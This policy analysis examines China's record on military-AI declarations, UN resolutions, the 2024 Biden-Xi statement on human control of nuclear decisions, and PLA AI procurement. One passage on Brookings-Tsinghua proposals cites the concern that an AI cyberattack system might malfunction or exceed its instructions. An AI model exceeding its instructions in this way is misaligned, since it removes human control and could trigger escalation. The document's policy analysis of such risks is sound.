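The summit in The Hague closed with a "call to action" written by its hosts, the Netherlands and South Korea. The call is easy to confuse with the Declaration, which the United States launched at the same event. China endorsed the call but not the Declaration. Every other permanent member of the UN Security Council also endorsed the call, except Russia, which the hosts had not invited. Fifty-seven governments agreed to it, but Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa were not among them. The call was modest. Its supporters promised to continue a global dialogue, and it invited states to develop their own "frameworks, strategies and principles" for military AI.

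The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". According to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024), about 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States, while some 30 that had sent representatives, including China, did not. The Blueprint called for "appropriate human involvement" in the development and use of military AI, including measures on human judgment and control over the use of force. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said that the first summit had been about shared understanding and that "now we are getting more towards action". Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN's disarmament research institute warned that many countries might not want to take part if the process went "too fast, too soon".

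The Blueprint also called for human involvement in decisions about nuclear weapons. Computing's headline, *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons*, is misleading because the Blueprint was mostly about other things. China may have disliked the nuclear clause, but two months later Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and China also refused the A Coruña text, which has no such clause.

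At the A Coruña summit in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the closing text before the summit ended. The number had reached 40 by late February, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later listed 45 countries, still without China, the United States, India or Israel. RSIS notes that this was the first REAIM text that neither superpower endorsed. It attributes this to lost momentum and worsening relations, including between the United States and Europe, where Trump's desire to acquire Greenland had caused alarm.

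Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* wrongly reported that China had stayed out of both earlier texts. The error matters because the Hague text is the only one China agreed to.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN. Their first resolution on AI in the military domain passed the First Committee in autumn 2024 by 165 votes to 2, with six abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Russia and North Korea voted against it.

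In December 2025 the full UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with five abstentions. The United States voted against it, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists every state that opposed or abstained, and China is not among them. China did vote that day, opposing a resolution on nuclear disarmament and abstaining on one about autonomous weapons, so it almost certainly voted for the resolution on military AI.

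| Text | Date | Support | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague | February 2023 | 57 governments | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration | February 2023, revised November 2023 | 54 states by March 2024 | Did not join | Wrote it |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | About 60 states | Declined | Endorsed |
| First resolution on military AI (committee vote) | Autumn 2024 | 165 for, 2 against | Did not vote no | Voted yes |
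| Second resolution on military AI | December 2025 | 167 for, 5 against | Almost certainly voted yes | Voted no |
| *Pathways to Action*, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 states, later 45 | Declined | Declined |

The 2025 resolution led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reported that China's disarmament ambassador took part but the United States did not attend. Ideas ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed anything binding, and the participants agreed on little beyond continuing to talk.

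### American authorship and the role of the UN

China's officials come closest to an explanation when they talk about the UN. In A Coruña, Li Chijiang called on states to "support the United Nations in playing its due role" and to build rules on "broad consensus", according to Geopolitechs' translation of the readout. The readout doesn't mention that China had declined the summit's closing text or give a reason.

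This preference fits well with China's absence from the Political Declaration. The United States wrote the text, largely from its own military's rules, and the members decide among themselves what to add. China would have been joining a group led by the government that was restricting China's supply of chips. The United States would have been very unlikely to join a Chinese declaration on those terms, even if the contents were sensible.

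The same preference doesn't explain China's record at the summits. The Netherlands, South Korea and Spain hosted them, not the United States. China endorsed the Hague text although it was not a UN document, and the United States also refused to sign in A Coruña.

The UN resolutions sponsored by South Korea and the Netherlands are a better comparison. China turned down the Blueprint from the Seoul summit, which South Korea hosted, but did not oppose the first resolution that autumn. In December 2025 it apparently supported the second, but two months later it turned down the A Coruña text. The sponsors were similar and the subject was the same, so the forum may explain why China responded differently.

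But the contents also differed. The 2025 resolution set up a meeting to exchange views, whereas the summit texts gave armies detailed advice. China evidently doesn't support a text just because it comes from the UN, since it abstained on the UN resolution on autonomous weapons. That resolution urged states to finish drafting elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

### Vague rules that favour whoever is ahead

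After the A Coruña summit, Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, gave a fuller set of reasons, which Geopolitechs summarised. The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party's Beijing committee, so Jin's article probably reflects views the Party finds acceptable, but it isn't a government statement.

Jin wrote that China doubted vague principles such as "responsible use". He also thought the text lacked any way to offset the lead of countries that developed the technology early, and that it could entrench Western dominance and limit developing countries' autonomy.

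The complaint about vagueness is fair, but it doesn't explain why China stayed out. REAIM (2026), the text from A Coruña, says the degree of human involvement "should be appropriate" to the operational context, the task and several other factors. An army could justify nearly anything under that wording. But China's own 2023 initiative asked for a "prudent and responsible attitude", which is even vaguer. Much of the A Coruña text is also more specific than anything China has proposed. It recommends audit trails, incident reporting procedures, training before operational use, and a national official responsible for military AI.

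Jin's point about early movers is stronger. The recommendations don't limit how far ahead a country may get, which China has complained about since 2021. They encourage technology cooperation with developing countries, "recognizing existing asymmetries", but this falls far short of China's demand that states remove barriers to trade in technology. A country that already has good testing centres and plenty of data could also meet the recommendations more cheaply than one without them.

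However, China has good laboratories and calls itself a major AI power, so such rules would not obviously harm it. Several developing countries evidently didn't feel threatened, since Ghana, Senegal and the Philippines endorsed the text, as did Kenya and Pakistan, which have both joined WAICO.

### Secrecy

China might have stayed out because it didn't want to reveal what the PLA is doing. Jin wrote that secrecy makes any rules on military AI hard to verify, and that China and the United States each fear the other would cheat. A government only needs to fear this if it expects to follow the rules itself.

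The texts require very little disclosure. Under the A Coruña recommendations, states would share information on policies, principles and oversight "where consistent with national security" and explore visits to each other's facilities only "where feasible", so each government would decide what to reveal. Most of the information the recommendations mention is about policy, and China has already promised "policy transparency".

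A member of the Political Declaration that published nothing would invite questions about why, particularly when the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is public. China would face questions about who in the PLA approves a new weapon, what tests it must pass and whether it has ever failed one. The Hague call only invited states to develop their own frameworks, so secrecy could help explain why China accepted that text and not the Declaration. But the Declaration's escape clauses are so wide that secrecy is unlikely to be the whole reason.

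### Freedom to develop

Jin also wrote that China is catching up rapidly in military AI and needs to keep "strategic space for independent research, development, and deployment". This reason deserves more weight than his others, because a Party-run newspaper has much more incentive to present a refusal as a matter of principle than to admit that China wants to avoid constraints. Wang reported a similar view from outside analysts in 2023, who thought China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in limiting its military options.

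Jin's argument has a gap. He describes the A Coruña text as lacking practical binding force, but also wants China to avoid "being constrained by unreasonable rules", and a text that can't bind anyone can't constrain China. He could reply that weak rules tend to become stronger over time, because governments quote them in later negotiations and customers start asking for them. American officials hoped this would happen with the Declaration, which they described as the beginning of a process leading to strong international norms.

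This explanation fits the widest range of cases. China has joined discussions about military AI but avoided standards that other governments wrote. It endorsed the Hague call, which mostly promised dialogue, and apparently voted for a UN resolution that set up a meeting. It stayed out of the Declaration, the Blueprint and the A Coruña text, all of which advised armies on how to build or use AI, and it abstained on a resolution that looked ahead to negotiations on autonomous weapons. But with only a handful of cases, it is easy to find a pattern after the fact, and a preference for writing its own rules would produce much the same record.

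### Relations with Washington

Bad relations with the United States are a poor explanation, because the dates don't fit. China endorsed the Hague call when relations were at their worst in years, less than two weeks after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina. It was not among the 45 countries listed as endorsing the US declaration in November 2023, two days before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco to repair relations, and it did not join afterwards. It turned down the Seoul text two months before the two leaders agreed on nuclear weapons in Lima.

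Poor relations with the United States probably made the Declaration less attractive to China, since joining would have looked like following an American lead. They don't explain China's refusal to sign at A Coruña, where the United States also refused.

### What does a refusal prove?

The American record is a reason not to read too much into China's. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* noted that the United States voted for the first resolution on military AI in 2024 and against the second in 2025. The two resolutions were similar, but the United States had a new president. It explained its vote by saying it would reject all efforts by the UN "to assert control over AI". That can't explain its refusal in A Coruña, since REAIM isn't part of the UN. American officials also had no obvious objection to recommendations that resembled their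 own Declaration. The refusal is better evidence of the Trump administration's dislike of international rules than of how carefully American forces test their weapons.

Jin judged the US and Chinese refusals by different standards. He wrote that the United States wanted to protect its technological lead, keep its policy ambiguous and avoid transparency. He explained China's refusal first by fairness and the interests of developing countries, and mentioned China's need for freedom only later. The motives he attributed to the United States would explain China's decision just as well.

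India's refusals are more informative than China's because India has given a reason that can be checked against other texts. It voted for the 2025 resolution as a whole but abstained on two paragraphs, and India (2025) explained that it rejects the view that human rights law creates obligations in armed conflict. The first recommendation from A Coruña asks states to comply with human rights law, and India is not on the list of endorsers, as one would expect from its explanation. China has not identified any paragraph that it would need to see changed.

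Endorsing a summit text isn't much better evidence of a state's intentions than staying out of it. Türkiye, a leading exporter of armed drones, abstained with China on the December 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons but endorsed the A Coruña text, which didn't require it to cancel any weapons.

China's refusals are therefore only slight evidence against the view that it intends restraint. They are stronger evidence against the view that it only wants credit for sounding responsible, especially in A Coruña, where signing would also have embarrassed the United States. The refusals fit better with a government that wants to help write the rules, or one that is hedging and doesn't want other governments' standards cited against it.

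China could help observers choose between these readings without endorsing the US declaration. The 2023 Hague call, the only one of these texts China has endorsed, invites states to develop national frameworks for military AI. China could act on that invitation by publishing the rules that PLA officers must follow before they approve or use an AI system.

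## What did Biden and Xi affirm about nuclear weapons, and does it limit anything?

On November 16, 2024, two months after China turned down the Seoul text, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met at a summit of Pacific economies in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". American officials had been asking China to agree to this since at least May 2024. China had never made this statement before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). It remains China's clearest agreement with a rival on military AI.

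### The American request

The request built on the promise the United States, Britain and France made in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The retired American general John Shanahan points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the UN working paper containing the promise didn't mention AI. But American officials came to treat it as a promise about AI and wanted the other nuclear powers to match it. Shortly before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that they would pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command, but they agreed only to hold talks on AI.

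On May 2, 2024, State Department official Paul Dean said the United States would welcome the same statement from China and Russia, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. Twelve days later, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first formal talks on AI. Those talks probably didn't deal with nuclear decisions, according to VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024).

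Tarun Chhabra, a White House official who had helped lead the American delegation in Geneva, said that summer that "all countries around the world should sign up" to keeping autonomous systems out of launch decisions. According to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, the White House also disclosed that China had refused to commit.

The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (July 2024) suggested that China refused because the United States had already made the promise, in its own nuclear policy and with its allies, so China would have made a concession and gained nothing new in return. China was also reluctant to discuss nuclear weapons with the United States at all. The two governments held one round of official nuclear talks in November 2023, and China suspended the talks in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

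Unofficial talks had gone better. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing had been bringing American and Chinese specialists together to discuss AI and national security since 2019, and Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says that these discussions laid the groundwork for what Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima. Brookings has an interest in saying so, but the talks do show that Chinese specialists had plenty of time to consider the idea before Xi accepted it.

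### What each government published

Biden and Xi did not issue a joint document. The White House published its *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) on the day of the meeting. The next morning, Beijing time, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two accounts: its formal readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), and, about three and a half hours later, a spokesperson's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

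| Subject | White House readout | Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | Address risks, improve safety, cooperate | Cooperate | Deal with risks, make AI safer, cooperate |
| Nuclear weapons | The leaders "affirmed the need" for human control over the decision to use them | The leaders "stressed the need" for it | The leaders "affirmed the need" for it |
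| Military AI | Consider the risks and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Absent | Consider the risks and "adopt a prudent and responsible attitude" |

The sentence on nuclear weapons is the same in all three texts, apart from one verb. It is very modest, because the leaders affirmed a "need", which is weaker than promising to act, and the need is to "maintain" control, so each government implied that it already had control. The sentence doesn't mention AI, though it directly follows a passage about AI in all three texts.

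The phrase "prudent and responsible" is China's, and appears in its 2021 position paper and again in Xi's 2023 initiative. In Lima, the United States accepted this Chinese phrase about military AI, and China accepted an American request about nuclear weapons. This looks like a trade, though neither government has described it as one. If it was, the United States gave up very little, because the phrase doesn't prohibit anything specific.

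The spokesperson's overview shows that China didn't reject the sentence on military AI, although the first Chinese text alone might have suggested that it did. A difference between two readouts can be a sign of disagreement, but China would hardly have objected to its own phrase, so whoever edited the readout probably just cut it for length.

Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the agreement did not come from any concern that either country was about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI. He said it reflected both countries' leadership in the technology. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* quotes him as saying that "a good place to start is with the straightforward proposition" that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. He also presented the agreement as a first step towards reducing a long-term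 risk. Sullivan had every reason to make the most of Biden's last meeting with Xi, so his modest account, in which the two leaders ruled out something neither was planning to do, is probably accurate.

### Why did China refuse in September and agree in November?

The Seoul text also called for human control over nuclear weapons. If that principle was all that mattered to China, it is hard to explain why China refused the text but affirmed the principle in Lima.

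The forum may explain why China refused in Seoul but agreed in Lima, though not why it also refused when the Americans asked it directly that summer. In Seoul, China would have been one of about 60 governments endorsing a text from an American ally, while in Lima Xi was one of two leaders speaking as equals.

Chinese diplomats may instead have been saving the concession for their leader. Officials in many countries hold agreements back so that a president has something to announce at a summit, which would explain both refusals. But if Xi wanted credit, he made little effort to get it. The Chinese readout puts the nuclear sentence near the end, after long passages on Taiwan, trade and the South China Sea. The Western press credited Biden, who "walked away with a big victory" according to *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024).

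China may also have been holding out for something in return. The most valuable thing the United States could have offered was looser controls on chips, and it didn't offer that. Xi complained about the controls in Lima, Sullivan said Biden's team was urging the next administration to keep them, and the United States tightened them in early December. Unless there was a secret bargain, China got only its phrase about prudence.

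Timing helps to explain why Xi would settle for so little. Donald Trump had won the American election eleven days before the meeting. Biden's officials wanted the sentence badly, but Trump's might not have cared about it, so Xi could probably get more for it from Biden than from Trump. Biden also had only two months left in office, too little time to follow up with awkward requests for details or inspections.

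The difference in wording may matter as much as any of this. The Seoul text repeated the 2022 Western formula, which covers the actions that inform and carry out a nuclear decision, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision. China could therefore refuse the Seoul text and accept the Lima sentence without changing its mind. The Americans have not published the wording they proposed over the summer, but Dean had asked China to match the Western statement, so they may have got agreement in Lima by asking for less.

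Timing and wording together fit the record best. Neither implies that China became more willing to limit its forces between September and November.

### From sensor to launch

An example shows how much the narrower wording leaves out. Suppose that during a crisis over Taiwan, a Chinese early-warning satellite detects several bright flashes over the Pacific. Software compares them with recordings of earlier rocket launches and labels them missiles. A second program combines the satellite data with radar tracks and estimates that eight warheads will hit Chinese missile silos in eleven minutes. Officers have a minute or two to accept or reject that assessment. Planning software then works out which Chinese missiles would survive and ranks three possible responses. Xi chooses one, officers send a coded order, and the missile crews check the code and fire.

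| Step | What people do now | What AI might do | Lima sentence | 2022 Western formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Watch satellites and radars | Tell missiles from fires or glare | Not covered | Covered if critical to the decision |
| Warning assessment | Judge whether an attack is under way | Merge data and estimate the odds | Not covered | Covered |
| Options | Prepare responses for the leader | Predict results and rank the responses | Not covered | Covered |
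| Order | Decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Make the decision | Covered | Covered |
| Execution | Send the order and fire | Send the order, assign targets, fire | Unclear | Covered |

In the example, a human makes the decision, so China has fully complied with the Lima sentence. But almost everything Xi knows about the attack comes from software, and if the flashes were sunlight, he has started a nuclear war by mistake.

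Something close to this happened in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov's job was to assess warnings, and he had no authority to launch missiles. A government could replace every officer in such a job with software without contradicting what Biden and Xi affirmed.

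This is roughly Shanahan's complaint. He supports the agreement but thinks it draws attention away from the harder problem that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information behind their decisions. People tend to trust machines too much, particularly when frightened and short of time. An error in one program can also spread to others and may reach leaders before anyone notices.

Leaders may not know that AI was involved. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many ordinary military networks feed information into them. An analyst might use a chatbot to summarise intelligence for an unrelated purpose, and the summary might end up in a briefing on nuclear options. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support such options. In 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear power intended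 to put AI directly into its formal procedures for nuclear decisions, but he considered AI's spread into neighbouring systems "all but certain".

Shanahan also describes the Lima agreement as covering the "authorization or execution" of a launch, which is more than the two leaders affirmed. A government that wanted to automate everything after the order could point out that a human had still made the decision.

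There are reasonable arguments for the narrow wording. Early-warning systems have used software for decades, and nobody could run one by hand. Better software might have caught the 1983 false alarm, which was caused by sunlight, before Petrov had to. Shanahan himself lists improved early warning among the ways AI could make nuclear war less likely. So China's acceptance of the narrow wording is not a sign of bad faith, especially since the United States accepted it too. But the wording leaves both countries free to use AI at most of the points where a mistake could cause a war. Three weeks after the meeting, Saltini and Pan (2024) made the related argument in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is not enough to manage the risks of AI in nuclear command.

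The sentence also doesn't cover AI used to find or target another country's nuclear forces. Shanahan warns that a country might be tempted to fire first if AI could reliably find its submarines and mobile missile launchers. China's demand that states give up "absolute military advantage" reflects the same fear, which is greater for China than for the United States because China has far fewer nuclear weapons.

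### What did the sentence cost China?

China probably gave up very little, for two reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

One is its policy of no first use. When China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964, it promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, and in October 2024 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated that the promise holds "at any time and under any circumstances". A government that plans to fire only after an enemy has used nuclear weapons has less need for a machine's speed, because it can wait until it is certain. Analysts believe that for decades China kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, so it could hardly have fired within minutes.

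The other is the Communist Party's insistence on controlling the army. Only the top leadership can order a nuclear launch, and a leader who won't let a general launch nuclear weapons on his own authority is unlikely to let a computer do it. A restrained Chinese government and an aggressive one would both want humans to make the decision, so the promise tells us little about which kind of government China has.

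However, the argument from no first use is weaker than it looks. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is moving towards being able to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. That would cut the time for a decision from hours or days to minutes. A false alarm could then lead China to use nuclear weapons first while its leaders believed they were retaliating. Whether China kept its no-first-use pledge would therefore depend on steps that the Lima sentence leaves out, such as detecting an attack.

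No first use could even make automation tempting, because a country that promises not to use nuclear weapons first has to worry that an enemy's first strike will kill its leaders. The Soviet Union had the same worry and built a system called Perimeter, which went into service in 1985. If someone had switched it on and it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, it would have passed the authority to launch to officers in a bunker. A fully automatic version would remove the officers. There is no public evidence that China has ever considered one, but if it has, keeping to the Lima sentence would mean giving up something of real military value.

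China's earlier refusal also suggests that agreeing had drawbacks, since governments don't usually resist a request for months if they have nothing to lose by granting it. But the drawbacks were probably diplomatic. China was giving up a bargaining chip, adopting an American standard and discussing its nuclear forces with a rival, which it had long avoided. A government that secretly planned to automate its missiles would have had to make the same concessions, so they are weak evidence of sincerity.

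The sentence names a specific decision, so a system that launched missiles without any human order would plainly violate it. Most of China's other statements on military AI can't be violated so clearly. But the two leaders didn't say when the human has to decide, so a leader who switched on an automatic system at the start of a crisis could claim to have made the decision then.

Other governments would have almost no chance of detecting a violation. Perimeter involved bunkers and special rockets, yet it was in service for about eight years before details appeared in the Western press. A change in software would be much easier to hide. Neither country has given the other any way to check compliance, although Xi listed matching "words with actions" among the lessons of the past four years when he spoke in Lima.

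It is harder to judge whether China has stood by the affirmation. China has not disowned it, but its 2025 passages on military AI do not mention nuclear weapons, though repeating the affirmation would have been easy.

China will very probably keep humans in charge of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. It had good reasons to do so before the Lima meeting, and it would lose as much as anyone from an accidental nuclear war. Those reasons are specific to nuclear weapons, so they don't make its promises about drones or targeting software any more credible.

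### A wider demand at the UN

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly voted on a much broader resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Mexico proposed it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The resolution demands human control and oversight of all command, control and communications systems for nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. It also urges the nuclear powers to publish policies explaining how they will ensure this. The preamble takes note of what China and the United States affirmed in Lima and calls for "other similar explicit declarations".

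The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. China abstained, as did India and Pakistan, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, the United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. The paper also reports that Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first.

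China's objection is more informative than its vote. A government worried about losing the benefits of AI in nuclear command presumably wants to keep the option of using it there. That needn't mean letting AI make decisions, since AI could also improve warning, and Yuan (2026) describes Chinese specialists discussing both the benefits and the risks. But the objection supports the idea that China accepted the Lima sentence because it covered so little. China agreed in Lima to human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a year later it would not vote for human control of the whole command system, even in a non-binding resolution.

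The United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution, although its demand was close to their own 2022 formula. If China's abstention is a sign of hedging, their votes are a stronger sign.

### Trump, Xi and "super intelligence"

Xi next discussed the subject with an American president in Washington in September 2026. According to the Chinese readout, quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026), the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse, and "AI must be kept under human control".

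Lonergan thinks the Chinese line about human control echoes the Lima sentence, but Xi may instead have been repeating his 2023 initiative. The line is vaguer than the Lima sentence because it covers far more, from chatbots to missiles. A system that fired nuclear missiles on its own would violate both, but a government could dispute almost any lesser case.

The people running the new Super Intelligence Dialogue are mainly economic officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng did the preparatory work in New York the weekend before the summit, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes their teams' exchanges on AI as part of trade consultations. That may be why both governments spoke of the "next" round when they announced the dialogue. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said that round would take place in November.

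It is unclear whether the November round took place. In a speech reported on November 11, Bessent said that the United States had begun the work "by establishing a new dialogue with China" and that the two countries were still setting up the channel for AI incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He did not mention the round. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, but that was a leaders' meeting with a long agenda.

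After Shenzhen, Bessent called the understanding on military AI one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. According to AsiaOne, he described it in a single interview first as human involvement in "any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes", then as a ban on autonomy "for major military actions", and then as human involvement in starting major operations.

Under the first version, a drone could not attack a truck unless a person took part in the decision. Under the last, a general could order an offensive and send out a thousand drones to choose their own targets, because a human had been involved in starting the operation. The first version is also odd because it assumes that AI will make military decisions and asks only that people be "involved".

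Bessent's account is much weaker evidence than the Lima readouts. In Lima, both governments published the same sentence within a day. After Shenzhen, one American official gave a television interview, and the Chinese readout didn't mention military AI. Trump spent part of the day arguing against global rules on AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). If Xi did agree to human involvement in all military decisions, it would be the widest commitment he has made on the subject, and China would have had good reason to publicise it.

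Still, Xi has raised human control of AI at two meetings with Trump since Biden left office. Neither government's account of those meetings, as reported so far, repeats the narrower Biden-Xi statement about nuclear weapons.

### What the two governments could add

Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the incident channel are not arms control, because they limit neither side's AI and provide no way to verify or enforce anything. She prefers to judge them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that give rivals a clearer view of each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. The United States and the Soviet Union adopted a series of these during the Cold War, beginning with the 1963 hotline. By that standard, the channel could be useful even if neither government trusts the other's promises, since a country that has just lost control of an AI system has a strong interest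 in saying so.

The channel would have to work during an actual incident, however. Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. Chinese officials also set a discouraging precedent in February 2023, when they refused to answer American calls about the surveillance balloon. The China specialist Carla Freeman, quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". That may be too slow for an AI incident, which could be over in minutes.

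The same article describes two sets of proposals from the Brookings–Tsinghua talks in September 2026. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. She worries that an AI system might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and that the country under attack couldn't tell whether its rival had ordered the attack. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes banning AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and from attacking nuclear command systems by itself. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy.

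Jiang's proposed ban on autonomous attacks would add more than his proposed ban on AI launch decisions, which largely repeats what Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima. An attack on China's warning network could blind it during a crisis, and its leaders might conclude that missiles were about to follow. Banning autonomous attacks would also require both countries to accept a limit on a kind of weapon they may want. Neither country has publicly endorsed Jiang's proposals. Lora Saalman, a specialist at SIPRI, observed in February 2026 that both countries were showing signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, even as they agreed on the principle of human control.

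The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 with no replacement, and in May a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed text. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, nevertheless thinks that an agreement on AI and nuclear weapons might be easier to reach than one on either subject alone. It has started a project to find measures that Beijing might accept.

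It also answers the common objection that AI changes too fast for any agreement to last. Armies take years to absorb a new technology into their training and routines, so an agreement reached now would apply while those routines were still taking shape. Because much of the technology is commercial, some standards for testing it are already public. The two governments could cite them in an agreement without revealing how their nuclear systems work, which removes one of China's usual objections to transparency.

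## Do the PLA's programmes and writings match the statements?

Outsiders can see the PLA doing little that contradicts China's statements, mainly because the statements permit so much. China asks armies to keep weapons under human control, not to seek absolute military advantage, to avoid using AI prematurely, to test it and to train its operators. Anyone checking the PLA against these requests first has to decide what would count as a breach.

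| Commitment | What would keep it | What would break it | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of weapons | Operators direct each weapon and can stop it | Fielding a weapon that picks its own targets and that nobody can call off | Requests for target recognition and swarm control; anti-radar drones are a doubtful case |
| No absolute advantage | Settling for rough parity | A lead so large that rivals can't retaliate | Efforts to catch up and to find American submarines |
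| No premature use | Holding AI back until it is reliable | Sending untested AI into operations | Many quick experiments, but no war in which to watch the results |
| Testing and training | Tests matched to risk, and operators who know a system's limits | Skipping either | General rules on equipment tests; little about AI |

### What the PLA asks companies to build

The best public evidence comes from notices the PLA publishes to attract suppliers. Researchers at Georgetown's CSET have analysed two large sets, both from 2023 and 2024. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (September 2025) covers 2,857 notices announcing the winners of AI-related contracts. Of the 1,560 organisations that won at least one contract, 338 won two or more. State-owned companies and research institutes with long ties to the PLA still lead, with eleven of the top fifteen places.

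Suppliers from outside the traditional defence industry won 764 contracts, according to Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US*. A company without state ownership supplied the PLA with the TB-001, a large drone similar to the American Reaper. According to a description quoted in Defense One (2025), this was one of the first known sales of a complete military system to the PLA by such a company. Shanghai Jiao Tong University signed fourteen public defence contracts for AI work in two years, according to a press report reprinted by Magzter. One was for a maritime "kill web", a network that connects sensors to weapons at sea.

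In the second study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the PLA, whether or not anyone won the contract. They used keywords and a language model to select and translate the documents, then read a large subset themselves. The PLA wanted software to predict unrest from news and social media, combine satellite images with radar and video, track ships and submarines, work out satellites' orbits, and defend or probe computer networks. Most requests had small budgets, and many allowed only three to six months, so the PLA was probably experimenting.

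The study has gaps where China's promises matter most. Probasco and colleagues mostly left robots and autonomous vehicles for later reports, and they found no requests for major weapons systems. Many requests were vague or served several purposes, so the study doesn't count them by function, and we don't know what share concerned targeting. It also omits references to individual documents, which are sensitive and no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check its examples.

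A request shows that some unit wanted a product, and an award notice shows that it hired a supplier. Neither shows that the product worked or that soldiers use it. Secret programmes, which probably include the PLA's most advanced weapons, don't appear in either set. CSET's earlier *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) examined nearly 350 contracts from 2020. The later sets are much larger, but the researchers collected them differently, so the increase doesn't measure how fast the PLA's interest has grown.

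### Do people still choose the targets?

American forces divide targeting into six steps: finding a target, locating and identifying it, tracking it, choosing a weapon and a time, attacking, and assessing the damage. Probasco and colleagues found that most of the PLA's targeting requests concern the first three steps and a few concern the last. Software that picks out a ship in a radar image can leave the decision to attack with an officer, so these requests are compatible with everything China has said about controlling weapons.

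Swarms are harder to judge. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. If one officer had to approve every attack, and 80 aircraft found targets within ten minutes, the officer would have seven and a half seconds for each. The officer would more likely approve the mission as a whole and let the aircraft divide up the targets. China has never said whether that counts as human control.

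In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe another request, for a system to command a "cluster" of unmanned vehicles using a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The system could strengthen human control by letting a commander direct the vehicles in plain language, or weaken it if the model misunderstands an order and nobody notices in time.

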